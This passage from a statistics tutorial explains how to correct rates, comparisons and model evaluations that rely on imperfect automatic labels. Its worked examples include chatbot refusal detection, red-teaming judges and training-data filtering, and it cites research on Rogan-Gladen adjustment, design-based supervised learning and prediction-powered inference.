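Label errors cancel out in a comparison only if they are the same on both sides. People often accept imperfect labels because they only want to compare two things and expect the errors to cancel out.

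Suppose the team uses its rules to compare two chatbots that each refuse 30% of requests. Chatbot A declines with stock phrases, so the rules catch 95% of its refusals. Chatbot B usually changes the subject instead, and the rules catch only 60%. For both chatbots, the rules also wrongly flag 5% of the replies that aren't refusals.

| Invented example | True refusal rate | Refusals caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
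|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30% | 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 32% |
| Chatbot B | 30% | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 21.5% |

Chatbot A seems to refuse 50% more often than Chatbot B, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. With 10,000 replies from each, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.2 points, so the gap looks beyond doubt. But label errors have made the measured gap wrong, and collecting more replies would narrow the margin of error without correcting the gap.

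Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the same problem in red teaming, where testers try to get AI systems to comply with harmful requests. Testers report the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a language model or a simple search for certain strings of text. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For this to happen, the judge must recognise 76% of successes and wrongly count 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can therefore still make one look easier to attack than the other.

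The problem in their constructed example also occurs in practice. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, earlier researchers noticed that a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, which few studies do.

### Correcting a measured rate

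If the team knows how often its rules err, it can work backwards from the measured rate. Let *p* be the measured rate and *θ* the true one. Let *q*₁ be the share of refusals that the rules catch, which is their recall and which statisticians call sensitivity. Let *q*₀ be the share of other replies that the rules correctly leave alone, called specificity. Then

*p* = *θ* × *q*₁ + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *q*₀).

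As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, collecting the terms with *θ* gives *p* = *θ* × (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The team's first rules flagged 27.5% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The adjustment gives (0.275 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.75 = 30%, which matches the true rate.

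It also corrects the comparison between the chatbots, as long as the team uses each chatbot's own error rates. It gives 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 30% for Chatbot A and 0.165 ÷ 0.55 = 30% for Chatbot B.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same adjustment for language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of items with both gold labels and the judge's labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the adjustment to a study in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar ones (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (specificity 0.968). The study used these estimates to correct rates across 65,704 pairs, under the stated assumption that both error rates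 were constant across all of them.

When the class is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If GPT-5.4 had called 10% of pairs similar, the correction would give 8.1%. But three errors in 94 pairs are also compatible with a true specificity of 0.91, which would give 1.3%. The correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% negative, so the study sets those results to zero.

The adjustment also becomes unstable when the labels are poor. It divides by Youden's J (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random guesses. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.75, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

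Using one calibration set for several systems saves labelling but can widen a false gap between them. Suppose the team pools replies from both chatbots and finds that its rules catch 77.5% of refusals. J is then 0.725 for both, and the "corrected" rates are 37.2% and 22.8%, which widens the false gap from 10.5 points to 14.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly label errors can distort a comparison on real data. Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large marked the answers. Mistral's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model separately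 gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful.

The PPI++ method, which starts from each model's gold labels and uses the judge's marks only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead. But it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true figure. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, and weakening the claim when J is low, but these checks can miss errors. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

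### Using a random sample of expert labels

The Rogan-Gladen adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for every reply of a given class, or at least that the calibration sample has the same mix of replies as the data. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a method that needs no assumption about the errors. They call it design-based supervised learning because it relies on how the team chose which replies its experts would label.

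The method is for researchers who want to relate labels to other variables, for example to test whether hate speech is more common among some groups of users. In one simulation, silver labels were 90% accurate, but when the analysis ignored the label errors, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The team first draws a random sample of replies for experts to label and records each reply's chance of selection. It then trains a model on the expert labels to predict the expert's answer from the silver label and anything else it knows about a reply. Finally, it gives every reply a corrected value:

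corrected value = *g* + (*R* ÷ *π*) × (*Y* − *g*).

Here *g* is the predicted probability of a refusal and *π* is the reply's chance of selection. *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the reply and 0 otherwise. *Y* is the expert's label, 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the team sends 500 of 10,000 replies to experts, so *π* is 0.05, and the prediction for a certain kind of reply is 0.1. Unsampled replies of this kind keep the value 0.1. A sampled reply gets 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18.1 if the expert calls it a refusal and 0.1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = −1.9 if the expert calls it an answer. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but the average over all replies of this kind is still right. If 30% of them are really refusals, the average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.3 × 18.1 + 0.7 × −1.9) = 0.30, even though the prediction was 0.1.

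The team then uses the corrected values in place of labels in its analysis, for example to compare refusal rates by chatbot. Egami and colleagues split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that the model doesn't predict labels it has already seen.

The method works however bad the silver labels are, as long as the team knows each reply's chance of selection and no reply has a chance of zero. An expert who reads only the replies on which the rules conflict breaks this condition, because the other replies have no chance of selection. The mixed review in the section on experts meets it if the team picks at random within each group. There the expert read 400 of 1,000 conflicting replies, a chance of 0.4, and 100 of the other 9,000, a chance of about 0.011. Each error found among the conflicting replies therefore represents 2.5 errors,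 and each one found among the rest represents 90. The expert found 160 errors in the first group and six in the second, which gives an estimate of 160 × 2.5 + 6 × 90 = 940, close to the true 950.

More accurate silver labels improve the method's precision but not its validity. Egami and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and using them without correction gave an estimate of misinformation's prevalence that was off by 9 points. With 100 gold labels, the method had no measurable bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the gold labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the silver labels were only 57% accurate, they barely reduced the typical error, which was 4.9 points with the method and 5.0 with the gold labels alone.

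The same comparison is possible for the invented refusal rate. With 250 randomly chosen gold labels and silver labels for all 10,000 replies, the margins of error are roughly:

| Invented example: method | Margin of error on a rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ± 5.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen adjustment | ± 4.9 points |
| Design-based supervised learning | ± 3.7 points |

To get the same precision from gold labels alone, the team would need about 600 of them.

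The method corrects rates and comparisons but not individual labels, so it doesn't help a team that has to decide what to do about each reply. It also requires the whole collection from the start, so the hypothetical team would have to draw a new expert sample for each month's replies.

### When the experts also make mistakes

Design-based supervised learning takes the expert labels as correct. In practice, two ordinary annotators often label the sample and an expert settles only some of the items. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to this arrangement by applying the correction twice. The first correction uses the expert's decisions to fix the annotators' labels:

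*M* = *μ* + (*V* ÷ *ρ*) × (*A* − *μ*).

*A* is the expert's decision, *V* is 1 if the expert looked at the item, *ρ* is the probability that the expert looked at it, and *μ* is a prediction of the expert's decision from the silver label and the annotators' labels. The second correction is the original formula with *M* in place of *Y*. The silver label can come from a language model, a trained classifier or a set of rules.

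In simulations with 50,000 items, one variable had a true effect of 1 on the label. Treating the two annotators' majority label as gold gave estimates of this effect that were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The annotators tended to err on the same difficult items, so combining their labels didn't remove the errors. Estimates made with the double correction had almost no bias.

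Using only the items that the expert settled also removes the bias, but it throws away the annotators' other labels. Compared with this, the double correction reduced the typical error by 17% when the silver labels and annotators were good, by 10% under more realistic conditions, and by about 1% when the labels were poor and the expert settled few items. On 116,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, the reduction was about 15%. The comments and the annotators' disagreements were real, but Chew and Williams had to build the "true" labels from another group's annotations.

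As with items on which the rules agree, the expert must also review a random sample of the items on which the annotators agree, selected with known probability. If the expert is wrong or applies a definition the team didn't intend, neither correction removes the error.

### Chains of filters

Some systems use rules to decide which items a better classifier will see. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train language models with little knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, so they removed documents on the subject from the training data. The collection had over 400 million documents, too many to read each one carefully.

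The first filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from documents known to be on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. The second filter is a classifier that selects which of the remaining 8% or so to remove. It was trained on nearly 200,000 documents, some labelled by experts and others by a language model.

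The list is good at catching documents on the subject but also catches many others. On one labelled test set it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 58% of those it caught were relevant. On another that included ordinary web pages, the figures were 98% and 44%. The classifier can correct these false alarms. In the data for the final phase of training, the list caught 9.4% of documents and the classifier restored almost half of them, so the two together removed only 5.0% of all documents.

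The classifier can't recover documents the list misses, because it never receives them. If the list finds 98% of the relevant documents and the classifier then recognises 90% of those, together they find 0.98 × 0.90 = 88%. A better classifier can raise that to 98% at most. The limit is much lower for the hypothetical team. A search for "I can't" or "I cannot" finds 77% of refusals, so if the team sent only the matching replies to an expert, the expert could find at most 77% of refusals.

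The recall of 98% may also be too high for ordinary web pages. The list had already caught every web page in the second test set, so that set couldn't be used to find pages it missed. The first test set contained the same kind of scientific documents that the terms came from. O'Brien and colleagues did recognise that their classifier might fail on other kinds of writing, and had a language model rewrite documents as lectures, exams and news articles to give it more varied text.

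They also tested the finished models on the subject, which gave a check that didn't depend on the labels. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 53%. A model trained on data filtered with only the word list scored 40%, and one whose final training phase also used the classifier scored 41%. On a harder version of the test, which left out questions that models could answer from the choices alone, the scores were 43%, 35% and 34%. Restoring the documents that the classifier approved therefore did little or no harm, though the filtered models still scored above chance.

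Few teams can test the end result this directly, but they can have the second filter or an expert check a random sample of the items that the first filter let through. The sample has to be large if the subject is rare. If a reviewer read 3,000 of the documents that the list let through and found nothing relevant, the true share could still be as high as one in a thousand, or about 375,000 documents in a collection of this size.

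## Testing the model on labels the rules did not make

The hypothetical team has thousands of silver labels, so it could easily hold some back to test its model. But the score would only show how closely the model copies the rules. Suppose the silver labels are right on 90.5% of replies, as the team's first ones were:

| Invented example: model | Score on silver labels | Score on gold labels |
|---|---|---|
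| Copies the rules exactly | 100% | 90.5% |
| Corrects half of the rules' errors and adds none | 95.25% | 95.25% |
| Always right | 90.5% | 100% |

The silver test ranks these models in exactly the wrong order, because a model's silver score falls each time it corrects one of the rules' errors. A team that chose its training settings by silver score would choose the model that copies the rules, so it also needs gold labels for model selection.

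Knowing how accurate the rules are helps only a little in estimating a model's true accuracy. A model with a silver score of 97% could be right on 87.5% to 93.5% of replies, and one with a silver score of 90.5% could be right on 81% to 100%.

### Silver and gold scores compared

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, trained a model to mark the vertebrae and discs in MRI scans of the neck. Radiologists had checked the outlines on about 40% of the scans in their dataset, and a model trained on those had outlined the rest. For 76 test scans with expert outlines, Juni and colleagues trained a second model to produce silver outlines, then scored the same predictions against both sets. The overlap score, which is calculated like F1, was 0.897 against the expert outlines and 0.973 against the silver ones. The two models had learned from many of the same expert scans and made similar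 mistakes, which counted as correct when scored against the silver outlines.

They also ran 63 statistical tests for differences in performance by sex, race and age. None was significant against the expert outlines, but 11 were against the silver ones, all comparisons between age groups. The gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller on the silver test (0.6 points) than on the expert test (2.7 points). But scores within each group varied only a quarter as much on the silver test, so the statistical tests detected a gap too small to matter clinically.

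The study covers 76 scans from one institution, and its silver labels came from a model, not from written rules. A model that has closely learned a set of rules should get similarly inflated scores on labels made by those rules. Mixing expert and silver labels in one test set hides this inflation. Only 76 of the 228 test scans had expert outlines. The model scored 0.947 on the full set, which implies about 0.972 on the silver-labelled scans.

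The drop was much larger in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, which classified records in the US Department of Energy's research archive by title and description. For specific keywords, models trained on the archive's own labels had an F1 of about 0.54 when tested on more of those labels and 0.03 when tested on gold labels. However, the silver test limited the models to 100 top-ranked candidate labels and the gold test did not, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the labels. The models still ranked the right keywords fairly high on the gold test, so the cut-off for assigning a keyword may also have been badly set.

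The result for broad subject categories is better evidence. The best F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.37, though the 0.64 came from a stronger kind of model. For similar simple models, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.37. The paper's author labelled all 1,000 gold records alone, with no check on agreement, so some of this drop may reflect one person's reading of the categories.

A silver test doesn't always give the wrong ranking. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* compared three classifiers that identify a client's main need from a caseworker's note. Its silver labels, which a language model had extracted, matched a careful reading on only 69% of 250 notes. The reader saw only the text, and gave the same label again to all 25 notes that appeared twice. These are the macro F1 scores:

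| Classifier trained on | Silver labels (6,254 notes) | Gold labels (250 of those notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic notes from a structured pipeline | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic notes from one-line prompts | 0.27 | 0.39 |

All three scores were higher on the gold labels, and the order stayed the same. The silver test may have favoured the top classifier, which had learned from the same extractor's labels, but that classifier also led on the gold test. The gaps between the classifiers were about ten points or more, wide enough that many label errors would not change the order. Scarinci and colleagues advise treating systems within a couple of points of each other as tied, even though they estimate that only 2.1% of their own labels are wrong.

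### Building a gold test set

The team should draw its test replies at random from the replies it wants to classify, before anyone writes a rule or reviews a label. If it waits, it will be tempted to reuse the replies its expert has already corrected, most of which were chosen because the rules conflicted on them.

The people who label the test set should not see the silver labels. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose its labels far more often. They also reported more confidence in their answers, so asking labellers how sure they are won't reveal the problem.

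Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, worked on a real version of the refusal task. They wanted to find every reply in OpenOrca, a collection of 4.2 million training examples for chatbots, that fails to deliver what the user asked for. The language model LongCat-2.0 judged each reply five times, and these votes served as silver labels. For the gold labels, Glass read 450 replies without seeing the votes, and a volunteer independently relabelled 150 of them. Their labels agreed closely (kappa 0.93). But Glass had written both the guideline and the language model's instructions, so this agreement shows only that two people can apply the definition consistently, not that the definition is a good one.

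A list of thirteen stock refusal phrases that many researchers use found only 4.1% of the replies that people had labelled as failures in the gold set, and another list found 5.4%. The invented rules, which catch around 80% of refusals, look optimistic by comparison. The gap is partly due to how failure is defined, because many of the OpenOrca failures are replies explaining that a passage doesn't contain the answer, and the thirteen phrases were designed for scoring attempts to make chatbots misbehave.

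A random sample would have contained few failures, so Glass and Miron took 150 replies from each of three groups:

| Votes for "failure" | Share of all replies | Majority label correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 94.75% | 146 of 150 |
| One to four | 3.97% | 95 of 150 |
| All five | 1.28% | 130 of 150 |

Any score has to correct for this oversampling. Raw agreement across the two unanimous groups is 276 out of 300, or 92.0%, but the group with five votes makes up half of that sample and only 1.3% of the replies in the two groups. Weighting each group by its real size gives 0.987 × 97.3% + 0.013 × 86.7% = 97.2%.

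Neither figure includes the replies with split votes, on which the majority label was right only 63% of the time. The hypothetical team should keep such replies in its test set and report results on them separately, because leaving them out makes any model look better.

It should also separate the replies its rules label from those they don't. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), rules decide which product names go to a classifier, which then confirms or rejects them. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.997 when tested by itself, but that score didn't account for the rules passing on only 75% to 86% of the true members of each category.

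In the same product data, 34% of the test items also appeared word for word in the training data. This overlap made almost no difference to the best model's score, but models that worked with whole words scored about one F1 point lower on items that weren't in the training data. Chatbots repeat stock refusals thousands of times, so the team should remove from its training data any reply identical to one in the test set.

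### How large the test set should be

With *n* test items and a measured share *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For recall, *n* is the number of refusals, not the number of replies. If the team labels 300 random replies, it gets these margins:

| Invented example: measure | Items that count | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% | 300 replies | ± 3.4 points |
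| Recall of 80% | 90 refusals | ± 8.3 points |
| Recall of 50% on replies that no rule labels | about 19 refusals | ± 22 points |

The last row matters most for detecting rule bias but is the least precise. To measure overall recall to within three points, the team would need about 680 refusals, which means sampling nearly 2,300 random replies. Adding replies from the group that no rule labels and reweighting the results would take less labeling.

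When the team compares two models on the same replies, only the replies that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show a difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 30 such replies among the 300, and the new model is right on 19 of them. Its accuracy is 2.7 points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

The medical study by Williamson and colleagues tested its models carefully with limited resources. They trained only on silver labels, kept every gold-labelled chart for testing, and oversampled some types of case, then reweighted. On 145 charts from one health system, their best model had a ranking score of 93 (interval 88 to 98). For the 40 patients in that group who had recently been vaccinated, the score was 77 (interval 63 to 92).

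Only some of the charts had two readers, who agreed with a kappa of 0.63 in one system and 0.67 in the other, so the gold labels were uncertain. The intervals don't include that uncertainty. The precision and recall are also slightly too high, because Williamson and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise F1 on the test charts.

### Rare outcomes

When a class is rare, a model can rank items very well and still have poor precision. Hong and colleagues simulated health records in which 5% of patients had the condition, and trained models on silver labels such as counts of diagnosis codes. In the most realistic scenario, the best method had a ranking score of 95 and a recall of 94%, but a precision of only 53%.

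The low precision comes mostly from the class balance, as with the song lyrics in the previous section. These figures imply that only about 4.4% of healthy patients get a false alarm. With the same error rates, precision would be 93% if the condition affected 40% of patients.

Each simulated test set had 200 patients, only about ten of whom had the condition. Across 2,500 simulated datasets, the precision of the best method had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A real team would have one such test set, so it couldn't tell whether a good result was due to luck.

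When an outcome is common, F1 can instead make a weak model look good. In the second health system studied by Williamson and colleagues, the models trained on text-based labels had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.84, higher than in the first system, but ranked patients little better than chance. About 69% of the sampled cases were real, so labelling every case positive would have scored about 0.82. Reporting that baseline next to the model's score makes the problem easy to see.

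Recall is the hardest figure to measure for a rare class because the missed cases are scattered among many negatives. In the OpenOrca sample, people found 130 failures among the 150 replies with five votes and four among the 150 with none. The first group represents only 54,000 replies and the second represents 4 million, so the four failures correspond to about 107,000 missed failures. Recall is therefore 30% after reweighting, compared with 97% (130 ÷ 134) from the raw counts. Glass and Miron warn that four cases are too few to rely on. The plausible range is about 15% to 53%, and they describe their labels as a subset of the failures rather than a complete list.

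They could have narrowed this range by splitting the large group in two. WildGuard, an existing classifier that recognised 94% of the human-labelled failures, had flagged about 243,000 of the 4 million replies. The flagged replies probably included many of the missed failures, so a few hundred gold labels from them and a few hundred from the rest would have measured recall better than 150 labels spread over the whole group.

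Hong and colleagues tried a similar approach with 1,028 real cases of possible anaphylaxis. They selected 80 from the tenth with the highest predicted probabilities, 80 from the lowest tenth and 40 from the middle. The selected charts mentioned anaphylaxis 4.8 to 6.6 times on average, depending on the model, compared with 3.1 times in a random sample. Nobody reviewed the selected charts for the study, so we don't know whether they contained more cases of actual anaphylaxis.

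### Adding silver labels to a gold test

A team can use silver labels to make a gold test more precise, as long as the gold labels decide the average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it works on the same principle as the corrections for population estimates in the previous section. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which for a model's accuracy is:

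estimate = *λ* × (silver accuracy on replies without gold labels) + (gold accuracy − *λ* × silver accuracy, both on the gold-labelled replies).

The team chooses *λ*, the weight given to the silver labels. If *λ* is 0, the estimate uses only the gold labels. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average even if the silver labels are biased, because the second part subtracts the bias that the first part adds.

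Suppose a strong language model labels all 10,000 replies and experts label 300 of them. The refusal detector matches the language model's labels on 86% of the other 9,700 replies and 84% of the 300. It matches the experts' labels on 88% of the 300. With *λ* = 1, the estimated accuracy is 86% + (88% − 84%) = 90%. The 300 replies seem slightly harder than average, and the formula adjusts for that.

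If the detector's true accuracy is 90%, the language model is right on 95% of replies, and their errors are unrelated, the best *λ* is about 0.65. The margin of error then falls from 3.4 points to 2.2. Getting the same margin from gold labels alone would take about 730 of them.

The gain depends on where the silver labels come from. If the team used its rules' labels to test a detector that copies the rules, the silver accuracy would be 100% everywhere. It would not help identify which replies the detector gets wrong, and the margin would stay at 3.4 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which works out how many gold labels a study needs, confirms that its formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when predictions are uninformative. The team should therefore use a labeller that was not used to produce the training data.

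The same method can estimate differences between competing models and average human ratings, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

Some teams test a new model version every few weeks and would like to avoid collecting new gold labels each time. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gold labels from earlier rounds to estimate how often each silver labeller misses a positive item or wrongly flags a negative one, then weights the labellers' votes accordingly in the new round. In the paper's data, seven labellers' agreement with the gold labels ranged from below 40% to above 80%, and two labellers from one round were absent from the next. The score from a simple majority vote could therefore change just because the labellers changed.

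The method assumes that each labeller's error rates stay the same. That is reasonable for a person with steady habits, but a written rule's error rates change whenever the chatbot's wording changes. A team that relies on rules should label a small new gold sample in every round.

### What to publish

Anyone who uses the model or its data needs to know how the labels were made. The hypothetical team could publish this:

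| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rules | The code for every rule, the method of combining votes, and the date of the version used |
| Share of labels reviewed | 500 of 10,000 (5%): 400 of the 1,000 replies with conflicting votes and 100 random others; 166 labels changed |
| Reviewers | One policy specialist, plus a chemist for laboratory questions; neither saw the silver label first |
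| Test labels | 300 random replies, drawn before rule writing; two people labelled each one without seeing silver labels, and a third settled disagreements |
| Results | Accuracy, precision and recall with margins of error, for all replies and separately for those that no rule labels |

The share reviewed is easy to misread without the method of selection, since a 5% review could consist entirely of conflicts.

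Published data should include a column giving the origin of each test label, so that others can calculate scores on the gold items alone. Juni and colleagues recommend this for any dataset that mixes expert and machine labels. The documentation should also explain what "expert" means. In Juni and colleagues' dataset, a researcher without medical training drafted the expert outlines, and one of six radiologists then revised each one. A reader who knows this can consider whether the drafts influenced the radiologists.

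A team that uses labels from a language model should name the model and publish the prompt. Glass and Miron gave the same instructions to LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared a single pass of each with the human labels on the same 450 replies. LongCat-2.0 matched the human labels on 83.3% of the replies and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50.7%.
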